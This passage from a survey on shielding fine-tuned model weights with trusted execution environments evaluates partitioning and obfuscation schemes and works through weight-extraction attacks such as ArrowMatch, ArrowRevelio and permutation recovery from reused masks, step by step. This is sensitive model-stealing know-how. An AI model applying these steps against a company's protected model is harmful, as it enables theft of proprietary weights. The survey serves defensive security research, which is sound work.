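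However, the gap may not come from a leak. The black-box attacker started from a public model with the victim's architecture, while the attacker who faced TEESlice started from a public ResNet18 with slices added. Zhang and his co-authors also tried a surrogate that started from the public ResNet18 alone and used no knowledge of the slices, which anyone with query access could build. Replacing the published black-box level with this surrogate's accuracy in all 12 cases lowers TEESlice's average ratio from 1.23 to 0.89. The surrogate's labels came from the TEESlice models rather than the originals, but the two are similarly accurate, so this should make little difference.

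The results for the ResNet18 victim suggest how much such figures can vary. On STL-10, the published black-box surrogate reached 21.66%, the surrogate that started from the public part of TEESlice reached 32.77%, and one with the original victim's architecture reached 32.86%. All three were versions of ResNet18. The second figure is 1.51 times the first, although neither of those two surrogates used any of the victim's weights.

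The better argument for TEESlice comes from its construction. If the TEE uses each mask only once, everything outside it consists of public weights, uniformly random numbers and products that anyone can calculate from them. A simulator that knew which public model the company had used could generate all of this without querying the victim. The relative claim requires this kind of argument, which does not depend on how well a particular attack performed. The argument does depend on fresh masks and a secure TEE, and it does not cover clues such as timing.

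The argument covers only what the company adds to a public base model. A company that trains its model from scratch has no public part to leave unshielded.

### Adapters for language models

The same division suits language models because many companies already fine-tune them by training small additions. The usual method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter's inner dimension is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. Li and colleagues treat adapters as slices, remove those whose weights are smallest in total, and keep the rest in the TEE.

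Language models also have attention layers, which multiply two matrices that both depend on the input. This causes difficulty for the masks. If the TEE masks both factors, *x* and *y*, with random values *r* and *s*, the accelerator returns

(*x* + *r*)(*y* + *s*) = *xy* + *xs* + *ry* + *rs*.

The TEE needs *xy*. It can compute *rs* in advance, but *xs* and *ry* depend on the new input, and calculating each takes as much work as calculating *xy* itself. Li et al. therefore replace some attention layers with a simpler form that avoids multiplying two such matrices. The simpler form is less accurate, so training determines how many layers the company can replace.

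Keeping every adapter in the TEE also adds delay, because data must move in and out of the TEE at each layer that has an adapter. To reduce this delay, *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields only the adapters that matter most for theft. It adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. It shrinks the shielded adapters and runs the others on the graphics processor.

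AegisGuard answered two to three times as fast as earlier partitioning methods and needed a quarter of the TEE memory. Surrogates reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held every adapter. But AegisGuard leaves some adapters trained on private data outside the TEE, so its security no longer follows from its construction. The evidence that it is as secure as full shielding depends entirely on how strong the attack behind the 39% figure was.

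*TensorShield* (2025) estimates how much each block of weights contributes to theft, then selects blocks to protect until the surrogate's accuracy is within a set margin of its level under full shielding, for example one percentage point above it. In the paper's illustration, this means protecting three blocks instead of eight. The method searches systematically for the smallest safe share, but it optimises the defence against one attack. If the evaluation uses that same attack, a result near the black-box level is expected and gives little information about other attacks.

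### How the baseline changes the ratio

The true relative accuracy is *v*/*q*, where, as defined earlier, *v* is with the exposed material and *q* is from queries and public material alone. An experiment measures only the best surrogates that the researchers managed to build, so it gives *v*′/*q*′, with *v*′ ≤ *v* and *q*′ ≤ *q*. A weak query attack makes *q*′ too small and the measured ratio too large. A weak attack on the exposed weights makes both *v*′ and the measured ratio too small.

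If the baseline is instead the accuracies of the public ResNet18 surrogates, which come from a different query attack, the average ratio falls from 4.28 to 3.08 for an unprotected model and from 3.76 to 2.73 for SOTER. SOTER still clearly fails, but how badly it fails depends partly on the baseline.

The ratio also makes equally serious leaks look different. Compare DarkneTZ on two datasets, with ResNet18 as the victim:

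| Dataset | Black-box level | DarkneTZ surrogate | Unprotected model | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 87.55% | 95.91% | 4.40 | 89% |
| UTKFace | 45.41% | 85.65% | 90.78% | 1.89 | 89% |

In both cases, the exposed layers closed 89% of the gap between the black-box level and the full model. The ratio is much lower for UTKFace because its black-box level is higher, so even stealing the full model gives a ratio of only 2.00.

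When the baseline is very good, the ratio can be close to 1.00 even if the theft is almost complete. *VeilTune* (2026) describes an attack in a related setting, where one company owns an adapter and another owns the data for training it. The data owner copies the adapter from what existing protocols reveal, and the baseline is a model that the data owner trains alone. If, for example, that model agreed with the true adapter on 92% of inputs, even a perfect copy would give a ratio of only 1.09.

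The number of labelled queries has a similar effect. The following invented figures, for a victim that is 90% accurate, show how the ratio can fall while the protection stays the same.

| Labelled queries | Time at ten answers a second | Accuracy from queries alone | Accuracy with the exposed weights | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 seconds | 20% | 88% | 4.40 |
| 5,000 | 8 minutes | 55% | 89% | 1.62 |
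| 50,000 | 83 minutes | 86% | 90% | 1.05 |

In the last row, the weights are just as exposed as in the first, but the attacker hardly needs them. The 1% limit therefore strongly affects the benchmark's ratios. That limit is reasonable for an attacker with few suitable inputs, but nothing in these schemes enforces it.

### Ratios of 1.00 and below

Sometimes the ratio is near 1.00 because both attacks failed. Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, with three text tasks. Two of these were deciding whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing is right about half the time on each, and an unprotected model scored 92.55% and 66.79%. The black-box surrogates scored 50.92% and 48.38%, and the surrogates built against TEESlice scored 50.92% and 46.93%. Neither attacker had learned anything useful, so the similar scores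 are little evidence of how much the exposed part could help an attacker.

A ratio near 1.00 can also occur when a scheme exposes almost the whole model. For ResNet34 on UTKFace, the surrogate built against Magnitude was 45.87% accurate and the black-box surrogate 46.16%, a ratio of 0.99. Yet Magnitude left 99% of the weights readable, and the attack on DarkneTZ in the same case reached 87.83%. The readable weights were probably still useful to the attacker. The surrogate probably did poorly because the public values that replaced the largest 1% of weights disrupted the network, and training on fewer than 200 labels did not repair it. An attacker who estimated the missing weights more accurately, trained longer or used other settings might have reached a much higher accuracy.

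Since *v* is never lower than *q*, the true ratio cannot be less than 1, so a measured ratio clearly below 1.00 also suggests that the attack did not make the best use of the exposed weights. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports a ratio of 0.94 for a newer form of obfuscation. Such results also distort averages, because poor attacks in some cases offset successful ones in others. Four of TEESlice's 12 ratios were below 1.00. If the attacker had used the black-box surrogate in those four cases, the average would have been 1.30 instead of 1.23.

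According to Li and colleagues, earlier papers on these schemes had retrained models from the exposed parts and found them about as accurate as black-box copies. The attackers in those tests did not start from a public base model. When Zhang and his co-authors gave attackers one, the average ratios were 3.76 or more.

*LoREnc* (2026), which protects selected parts of a model and its adapters, aims for "practical empirical resistance" to known ways of recovering weights and does not claim that recovery is impossible. A measured ratio of 1.00 can support a claim of such resistance for the attacks, models and query limits tested. Ruling out other attacks requires an argument about everything a scheme exposes, like the one TEESlice has for its public weights and fresh masks.

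## Fast obfuscation by permutation, scaling and structured masks

Partly shielded models fail because the attacker can read most of their private weights directly. Weight obfuscation avoids this by disguising every large weight matrix before it leaves the TEE. The protection then depends on how well the disguise hides the weights, but the disguises that hide them best are too slow to use.

### Why a fully random mask is too slow

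A fully random mask *R* would hide the weight matrix *W* well, but to remove it the TEE would have to calculate *XR*, which takes as many multiplications as *XW*. In BERT-Base, an openly available language model from Google, many of the matrices are 768 × 768, so either product takes 768² = 589,824 multiplications per token. The TEE cannot calculate *XR* in advance because it depends on the user's input.

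Memory is another obstacle. Random masks for a model with seven billion weights would take up several gigabytes, according to Xiong, while the secure memory of an edge device is typically limited to 128 megabytes. The TEE could regenerate the masks from a short key, but it would still have to do the multiplication.

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) state the limit in general terms. For *l* tokens, the offloaded multiplication takes on the order of *n*²*l* operations, so the TEE's share should grow only as *nl*. Seven of the eight earlier schemes they compared keep to this limit. The eighth, GroupCover, mixes columns in groups and makes the TEE do much more work.

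### Four cheap operations

Zhou and colleagues found that the fast schemes they examined disguise their weights with only four operations. The table gives the TEE's work for one token and a 768 × 768 matrix.

| Operation | Released matrix | How the TEE recovers *XW* | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | *WΠ* | Puts the columns of the result back in order | None |
| Column scaling | *WD* | Divides each column of the result by its secret factor | 768 divisions |
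| Sparse mask | *W* + *S* | Subtracts *XS* | About 5,900 multiplications if *S* changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | *W* + *L*, with *L* = *AB* | Subtracts (*XA*)*B* | 1,536 multiplications for rank 1 |
| Fully random mask, for comparison | *W* + *R* | Subtracts *XR* | 589,824 multiplications |

*Π* is a permutation matrix, which reorders columns, and *D* is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. The sparse mask *S* is zero almost everywhere, so the TEE can skip nearly all of the multiplication.

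A low-rank mask can change every weight yet require little computation, because it is the product of a tall thin matrix *A* with *r* columns and a short wide matrix *B* with *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4) produce the rank-1 mask [[3, 4], [6, 8]]. Instead of multiplying the input by the full *n* × *n* mask, the TEE multiplies it by *A* and the short result by *B*, which takes 2*nr* multiplications per token. The drawback is that the mask's columns are related. In the example, both columns, (3, 6) and (4, 8), are multiples of (1, 2).

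Arithmetic accounts for only part of the recovery time. Zhou and colleagues timed recovery for 768 tokens in a Python prototype. Scaling took 0.87 milliseconds and a rank-4 mask took 9.51, while the GPU needed about 0.25 milliseconds for the whole matrix multiplication. Permutation took 4.12 milliseconds although it involves no arithmetic, because the TEE has to move the numbers in memory.

Six published schemes use the four operations as follows.

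| Scheme | What it does to a weight matrix | Form |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Multiplies the whole matrix by one secret number | *WD*, with equal factors |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders the matrix, with a different order in each layer | *WΠ* |
| TSQP | Trains the weights to look unlike the public ones and keeps their scale secret | *WD* |
| NNSplitter | Changes about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the originals in the TEE | *W* + *S* |
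| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | *W* + *L* |
| ArrowCloak | Scales each column, adds a multiple of one shared vector and reorders the columns | (*W* + *L*)*DΠ*, with *L* of rank 1 |

Magnitude, which keeps the largest 1% of weights in the TEE, also fits this description because removing those weights from the released matrix is the same as adding a sparse mask. Besides saving time, LoRO reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes by building the masks for all layers from a few shared factors.

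### Every cheap combination has the same form

A designer might hope to gain security by applying these operations many times in a complicated order. Zhou and colleagues proved that this adds nothing new. Any combination of the four that stays cheap can be rewritten as

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*,

which is one sparse mask, one low-rank mask, one scaling and one permutation. The proof moves the operations past one another until they are in this order:

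1. Scaling and permutation can change places if the factors change places too. Swapping two columns and then multiplying the new first column by 2 and the new second by 3 gives the same matrix as multiplying the original columns by 3 and 2 and then swapping them. All the scalings therefore merge into one, and so do all the permutations.
2. A mask keeps its type when its columns are scaled or reordered. A sparse mask has as many non-zero entries as before, and a low-rank mask has the same rank.
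3. Two masks of the same type add up to one. The number of non-zero entries, or the rank, is at most the sum of the two.

Take a scheme that scales the columns by *D*<sub>1</sub>, adds a low-rank mask *L*<sub>1</sub>, permutes the columns and scales them again by *D*<sub>2</sub>. The rules turn this into

(*WD*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>1</sub>)*ΠD*<sub>2</sub> = (*W* + *L*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>)*D*<sub>1</sub>*D*′<sub>2</sub>*Π*,

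where *D*′<sub>2</sub> contains the factors of *D*<sub>2</sub> in a different order. Four steps have become three, and an attacker who can undo the three does not need to know that there were ever four.

The condition that the combination takes little computation is essential. Enough low-rank masks added together would amount to a fully random mask, but each one adds to the TEE's work. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a mask of rank 384 already takes as many multiplications as computing *XW*.

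The theorem covers only combinations of these four operations, so a scheme that uses another fast operation could still be stronger. It also implies that an attack on the general form threatens every scheme in the family.

### ArrowMatch: matching columns by direction

A column of a weight matrix is a vector with a length and a direction. Permutation moves the column to another position in the matrix and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. The ratios that stayed the same in the earlier two-column example describe the directions of those columns.

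Wang and colleagues realised that an attacker can recognise these directions, because fine-tuning barely turns them. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows *a* and *b* point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for columns that point in the same direction and 0 for columns at right angles, and cosine distance is 1 minus this value. In tests with three models and four datasets, the average cosine distance between a fine-tuned column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees. Gaps this large are normal for columns with hundreds of entries, because unrelated columns of that length are almost always close to right angles.

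An example with two columns shows how their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this.

1. The public base model has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fine-tuning changes them to the private columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).
2. The TEE multiplies the private columns by 2 and 3, which gives (2, 0.2) and (0.3, 3), and then swaps them. The attacker sees (0.3, 3) followed by (2, 0.2).
3. The attacker compares each exposed column with each public one. The cosine similarity of (0.3, 3) is 0.995 with (0, 1) and 0.10 with (1, 0), so this column came from the second position. The other exposed column matches (1, 0), also at 0.995. The permutation is no longer secret.
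4. The attacker shrinks each exposed column to the length of its public partner. The column (0.3, 3) becomes about (0.0995, 0.995), within 0.5% of the private column (0.1, 1).
5. The attacker trains the resulting model briefly on a small number of labelled queries to correct the remaining errors in length.

The small first entry, which fine-tuning added, is still there after the rescaling, so step 4 does not replace private knowledge with public knowledge. A negative scaling factor would reverse the arrow, but the attacker could allow for that by ignoring the sign of the cosine.

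SOTER needs even less work because it multiplies every weight by the same secret number. Xiong describes an attack that estimates this number by comparing the variance of the exposed weights with that of the public weights. If the exposed weights vary five times as widely as the public ones, the number is about 5.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch against SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and a scheme called Tempo. The victim models were BERT-Base, a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. The attack found the right position for at least 99.98% of columns in the models for which they reported this figure. The average relative accuracy was 1.67, compared with 1.70 for an unprotected model. Results were about the same for models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters.

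These ratios are lower than ShadowNet's 4.28 in the 2023 benchmark, but the black-box level was much higher here. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, a BERT surrogate built from public material and queries alone reached 55.28%. The surrogate built from TransLinkGuard's exposed weights reached 91.74%, closing 99.7% of the gap to the unprotected model's 91.86%.

TSQP resisted best, but only by a small margin. It trains the private weights to differ from the public ones, so its columns turn further during training. But a company can't turn them far without losing the abilities that made the public model useful. On a set of food photographs, the TSQP surrogate reached 81.83%, compared with 36.25% at the black-box level and 91.49% without protection, which closed about 83% of the gap between those two levels.

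Earlier papers had tested such schemes with a much weaker attack, which starts training directly from the disguised weights. That attack had an average relative accuracy of 0.64 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A ratio below 1.00 is a sign of a poor attack rather than a strong defence. The columns of a scrambled model can still be intact even though the model gives useless answers.

### Why a sparse mask does not hide the direction

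NNSplitter adds values to the weights, so it can change a column's direction. But if it changes 0.002% of the entries, only about one column in 65 in a BERT-sized matrix contains a changed entry. Even a mask that covers 1% of the weights leaves about 760 of a column's 768 entries unchanged. The column's direction therefore changes very little unless the changed entries are huge, and huge entries are easy to notice.

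To find the changed entries, Zhou and colleagues match each exposed column with its public counterpart and estimate the scale between them. They then mark the entries that differ most from the scaled public values, after allowing for how much each row and column usually differs. In a test on BERT-Base, they found more than 99% of the mask's entries, and less than 1% of the entries they marked were wrong. The attacker replaces the marked entries with the public values and adjusts them through further training.

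### ArrowCloak's shared mask

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop their own attack. It turns every column away from its original direction by adding a multiple of a secret vector *g*. The scheme first builds *g* as a random combination of the private columns. It then replaces each private column *w*<sub>i</sub> with

*d*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>i</sub>*g*,

where *d*<sub>i</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub> are secret numbers, and finally permutes the columns.

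The TEE can correct the result quickly because all the columns share the same *g*. It calculates *Xg* once, which takes only *n* multiplications per token. After putting the columns back in order, it subtracts *c*<sub>i</sub> times *Xg* from each column and divides by *d*<sub>i</sub>.

On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE, ArrowCloak ran the larger GPT-2 model 3.6 times as fast as the TEE alone, and the ViT model 2.4 times as fast. The GPT-2 run took 6.4 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a similar system that did not disguise the weights. Recovering the results in the TEE took 41% of ArrowCloak's time, while computation on the graphics processor took 16%.

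The disguise also worked against ArrowMatch. The average cosine distance between an exposed column and its public partner rose to 0.90, close to the 1.00 for unrelated columns. Relative accuracy fell from 1.65 for the best earlier scheme to 1.10, which Wang and colleagues considered very close to ideal protection. Individual values ranged from 0.90 to 1.33, so the exposed weights may still have helped the attacker in some cases.

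This test measured only how well ArrowCloak resists an attack it was designed to resist, so the researchers also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography.

### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Learning with Errors is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. The secret is a list of whole numbers, *s*. Each clue consists of a random list *a* and the number

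*b* = *a*·*s* + *e* mod *N*,

where *e* is a small error and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. With *N* = 97 and the secret (3, 5), the list (10, 20) gives 130, which leaves a remainder of 33. An error of 1 makes it 34. Someone who sees only (10, 20) and 34 has to find (3, 5).

Ordinary algebra would reveal the secret from a few clues if they contained no errors, but cryptographers know of no efficient way to find it when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns. Many encryption schemes rely on this problem, which is closely related to hard questions about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

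To connect ArrowCloak with this problem, Wang and colleagues wrote the public matrix *P* as

*P* = *O*(*W*)·*K* + (*P* − *W*),

where *O*(*W*) is the released matrix and *K* is the secret matrix that would undo the disguise. The equation resembles the one above, with *P* in the place of *b*, the released matrix in the place of *a*, *K* as the secret and the change from fine-tuning as the error. They then rounded everything to whole numbers and checked that the errors had roughly the bell-shaped distribution and the minimum spread that they took the problem to require.

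In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument does not establish security, mainly because it runs in the wrong direction. A proof of hardness would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Rewriting ArrowCloak as a case of Learning with Errors shows at most that someone who could solve the general problem could break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, just as 3*x* = 12 is easy to solve even though systems of polynomial equations are very hard to solve in general.

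The rounding step is also wrong, because Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by the same large factor before rounding. A product of two matrices therefore contains that factor twice, while the other terms contain it once. With a factor of 10, for example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 becomes 5 × 4 = 2, which is false. Taking remainders does not correct the mismatch.

Finally, Learning with Errors is believed to be hard when the lists *a* are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. But in ArrowCloak, the released matrix and the supposed errors both depend on the private weights. Without the remainders in Learning with Errors, an attacker can often find the secret by least squares, a standard way of fitting equations to noisy data.

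Liu and colleagues also tested whether the errors in real models had the required shape. All 73 layers passed in BERT, but only one of 48 passed in a ViT model, and two image generators with 128 layers each had none that passed. Every layer passed the test of spread, which is unsurprising because multiplying the weights by a larger factor before rounding increases the spread.

A scheme may still be secure even if its security proof fails, but Liu and colleagues later broke this one.

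### ArrowRevelio: finding and removing the mask

The ArrowRevelio attack exploits the shared vector *g* that makes ArrowCloak fast. The mask hides the direction of each individual column, but it shifts all the columns along the same line, a pattern visible in the matrix as a whole.

The measured cosine distance of 0.90 indicates how visible the mask is. It corresponds to a cosine of 0.10, so a mask at right angles to the column must be about ten times as long as the column. About 99% of the squared length of a typical exposed column then lies along one line. A weaker mask would be harder to find but would also hide less. A mask as long as the column would reduce the cosine only to about 0.71, and ArrowMatch could still find the right partner, because the next best candidate has a cosine of about 0.20.

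The attack has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from all the exposed columns and apply singular value decomposition. This standard method finds the direction in which the columns vary most, then the next, and so on. The leading direction is an estimate of *g*.
2. Remove this direction from the exposed columns and from the public ones. To do this, subtract from each column its component along the estimated direction.
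3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every exposed column with every public one. Then choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total.
4. For each matched pair, find the scale and the amount of mask that best explain the exposed column. Subtract the mask and divide by the scale.

A third coordinate in the earlier example shows how this works. Let the public columns be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the private ones (1, 0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1, 0). As a simplified mask, take *g* = (0, 0, 1), although the real scheme would build it from the private columns. The TEE multiplies the private columns by 2 and 3, adds 10*g* to one and 20*g* to the other, and swaps them. The attacker sees

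(0.3, 3, 20) and (2, 0.2, 12).

ArrowMatch now fails because it would assign both exposed columns to the same position. Both are closest to the first public column, with cosines of 0.71 and 0.81.

The two exposed columns have a cosine of 0.98, although the private columns behind them point in very different directions. Even without subtracting the average, singular value decomposition of these two columns gives a leading direction of about (0.05, 0.11, 0.99), roughly 7 degrees from the true mask. The estimate becomes far more accurate with hundreds of columns, so we can assume the attacker has found (0, 0, 1) exactly.

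Removing this direction sets the third coordinate of each column to zero. The exposed columns become (0.3, 3, 0) and (2, 0.2, 0), and the public columns become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The correct pairs again have a cosine of 0.995.

The attacker now knows that (2, 0.2, 12) belongs to the public column (1, 0, 1). The best fit to the exposed column is 2 times the public column plus 10 times the mask direction. Subtracting the mask leaves (2, 0.2, 2), and dividing by 2 gives (1, 0.1, 1), which is exactly the private column. The same calculation turns the other exposed column into (0.1, 1, 0).

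### What the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues tested ArrowRevelio on six fine-tuned models, using the coefficient distributions from ArrowCloak's published code. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the permutation in each model. For the three classifiers, the estimated mask direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

| Victim and task | Permutation recovered | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Same answer as the victim |
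|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 photographs | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The copy of a model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with its victim on 98.35% of the output. Two image generators were harder to reproduce exactly. In sample pictures, the copy of one of them, an emoji generator, drew the same main subject as its victim but with different accessories and background patterns.

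The attack needed the public base model and one exposed version of each matrix, and it took about 12 seconds for BERT. It used no labelled data and didn't query the victim. In the extraction game, an attacker wins by coming within five percentage points of the victim, and this attack would win against all three classifiers.

The result also shows that a weak attack can make a leak look much smaller than it is. For BERT on film reviews, ArrowMatch had reached 73.51% against ArrowCloak. ArrowRevelio reached 91.86% on the same task without any training, so the exposed weights already contained almost the whole model.

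The attack recovered BERT's permutation completely, even though BERT had passed the tests on the errors in every layer. Liu and colleagues also built an artificial ViT model whose changes from the public model were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and they still recovered 99.91% of its permutation.

ArrowRevelio depends on the attacker choosing the right public base model. With an independently trained version of GPT-2, it recovered 0.09% of the permutation, and the copy classified 51.83% of film reviews correctly, about as good as guessing. An attacker can detect a wrong base model without querying the victim, because the best match for each column is then hardly better than the second best. A company that trains its model from scratch would not be exposed to this attack, and Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simpler disguises may be enough in that case.

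### Masks of higher rank

The natural fix is to replace *g* with *r* secret vectors, so that the mask has rank *r* and the attacker has to find all *r* directions. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with film reviews. The last column of the table compares the number of multiplications the TEE needs to remove the mask with the number it would need to compute all the protected matrix products itself.

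| Mask rank | Permutation recovered | Copy gives the victim's answer | TEE's work compared with no offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker could find the mask's rank from the singular value decomposition, which also measures how much the columns vary in each direction. This measure drops sharply after the last mask direction. In every layer and at every rank tested from 2 to 512, the largest drop gave the correct rank. Even at rank 512, 256 directions remained free of the mask, enough to match nearly all the columns.

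The copies got worse because the attacker can't separate the mask from the change that fine-tuning made within the mask directions, so the fit in step 4 leaves the public model's values in those directions. With one mask direction out of 768, this barely affects the copy. With 512, two thirds of the directions in each column come from the public model, and the copy agrees with the victim about as often as a coin toss would.

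By then, the TEE needs as many multiplications to remove the mask as to run the protected layers without the accelerator. These are operation counts, and actual times would depend on the hardware. Still, the repair brings back the problem with the fully random mask, because the mask hides more only as removing it takes more computation.

Intermediate ranks are not clearly safe either. At rank 256, the TEE does half of the full work, and the copy still agrees with the victim on 74% of reviews. An attacker could improve the copy by training it on labelled queries, as ArrowMatch does. Liu and colleagues did not use labelled queries, so their figures for the higher ranks may understate what an attacker could achieve.

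### All four operations at once

A company could still combine all four parts and release (*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*. Zhou and colleagues attacked this general form and five of the schemes with a method that compares several views of the same matrix. They tested it on ten combinations of model and task, using four models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

| Disguise | Average accuracy of the surrogate | Relative accuracy |
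|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.54% | 1.45 |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 1.45 |
| TSQP | 90.53% | 1.45 |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 1.45 |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 1.45 |
| All four operations | 89.97% | 1.44 |
| No protection | 91.11% | 1.46 |
| Black-box level | 62.51% | 1.00 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the schemes mean little. Using all four operations protected the models barely better than using one.

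LoRO's result is the most striking, because Xiong had reported a relative accuracy of 0.94 for it. LoRO uses neither scaling nor permutation, so an attacker can subtract the public matrix from the released one. This leaves the low-rank mask plus the small change from fine-tuning, and singular value decomposition should mostly separate the two if the mask is strong and its rank is low.

In all these schemes, each released column still contains only one private column, apart from the masks. Stronger disguises have to mix private columns together, as GroupCover and some newer transformations do. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the resulting choice as one between slow schemes with security guarantees and fast but insecure ones.

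## Secrets used more than once

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio need only one copy of the disguised weights, but other attacks exploit reused secrets. A TEE that masks its traffic needs new random numbers for every request, but using them is slow, so some fast schemes recombine a few old ones. An attacker who collects enough traffic can work out what the recombined numbers have in common.

### The one-time pad

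*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the rows of a weight matrix *W* in a secret order. The accelerator gets the right product only if the numbers in the input are in the same order, so the TEE reorders each input first. But the attacker has already seen these numbers in their ordinary order, because the accelerator calculated them, and could find the secret order by comparing the two lists. The TEE therefore adds a random mask *m* to the input *a* before reordering it, and later subtracts *mW* from the accelerator's result.

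This kind of mask is called a one-time pad. As in TEESlice, the TEE works with remainders after division by a large prime, so the masked value contains no information about the input.

Masking fully hides the inputs only if the TEE uses each mask once. For example, if it adds the mask 90 to the inputs 20 and 25 modulo the prime 97, the results are 13 and 18. These still differ by 5, so anyone who sees both masked values can learn the difference between the inputs.

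### Ten stored masks

To remove the mask, the TEE needs *mW*, which takes as much work to calculate as *aW*, the product it offloaded to the accelerator. Saini and colleagues measured this overhead for Llama-3-8B, where the matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. The matrix takes up about 224 megabytes when stored as 32-bit integers, while they put TrustZone's protected memory at 16 to 64 megabytes. Even on a server processor with an Intel TEE, the multiplication took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers.

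There is a much faster way. Before the first request, the TEE prepares a small set of secret masks *n*<sub>1</sub>, …, *n*<sub>K</sub>, called a basis, and stores them with their products *n*<sub>1</sub>*W*, …, *n*<sub>K</sub>*W*. For each input, it draws random coefficients *α*<sub>i</sub> and forms

*m* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *α*<sub>K</sub>*n*<sub>K</sub>.

The correction is then *mW* = *α*<sub>1</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub>*W*) + … + *α*<sub>K</sub>(*n*<sub>K</sub>*W*), so the TEE only combines vectors it already has. With ten stored masks, this takes 0.7 megabytes and 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

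SOTER uses a basis of ten vectors for its integrity checks. TransLinkGuard is a less certain case, because its design calls for one-time pads. Saini and colleagues argue that it could not run a large language model at a useful speed without a stored basis, and they attacked their own simulation of a version that uses one. Masks newly generated for each use would resist their attack.

### Masks that lie in a plane

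The coefficients are new each time, but the masks they produce are not fully random. Suppose that an input has three numbers and the TEE stores two masks, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Every combination has the form

(*α*<sub>1</sub>, *α*<sub>2</sub>, 2*α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>).

The third number is always twice the first plus the second, so all the masks lie in one plane. Suppose also that the TEE secretly moves the first number to third place, the second to first place and the third to second place. The attack published in February 2026 finds this order as follows. (The example uses ordinary whole numbers, but the algebra also works with remainders.)

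1. The attacker sends the TEE (0, 0, 0) twice and gets back two reordered masks, say (5, 11, 3) and (1, 9, 4).
2. Both satisfy *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub> + 2*y*<sub>3</sub> = 0, and they determine the plane completely. The attacker now has a formula that gives zero for every mask.
3. The attacker sends (1, 0, 0). The TEE adds a new mask, (2, 7, 11), and returns the sum (3, 7, 11) in its secret order, as (7, 11, 3). The formula gives 7 − 11 + 6 = 2. The mask contributes nothing to this, so the 2 comes from the attacker's own 1, which must be in third place, where the formula multiplies by 2.
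4. The attacker sends (0, 1, 0) and gets back, for example, (2, 3, 1). The formula gives 1, so the second number moved to first place. The third must have moved to second place.

For longer inputs, the attacker replaces the single formula with a projection that removes everything in the *K*-dimensional space of masks. For an input of length *d*, the attacker needs about *K* messages of zeros and *d* messages that each contain a single 1. The attack succeeded in every simulation with *K* samples of the masks and in none with fewer. The attacker does not need to know *K* in advance, because after *K* independent samples, further ones add no new direction.

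The attacker has to replace the accelerator's real outputs with chosen numbers, which the usual "honest but curious" assumption does not allow. Saini and colleagues mention that a TEE could watch for repeated zeros and end the session, but this would leave the flaw in place. An attacker could instead send the same ordinary input many times and subtract one result from another. The input cancels, leaving the difference between two masks, which lies in the same space as the masks.

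### From one layer to the whole model

The attack continues through the model one layer at a time. Knowing the row order, the attacker can restore the original matrix. The TEE passes the layer's result to the next layer in another secret order, which the attacker finds in the same way. The attacker uses that order to recover the next layer's attention matrices and the first part of its feed-forward block, then repeats the procedure. For the first layer, the attacker gets the order from the reordered token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words of the prompt.

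The table shows the effort per layer with ten stored masks.

| Model | Length of the masked input | Messages to the TEE | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
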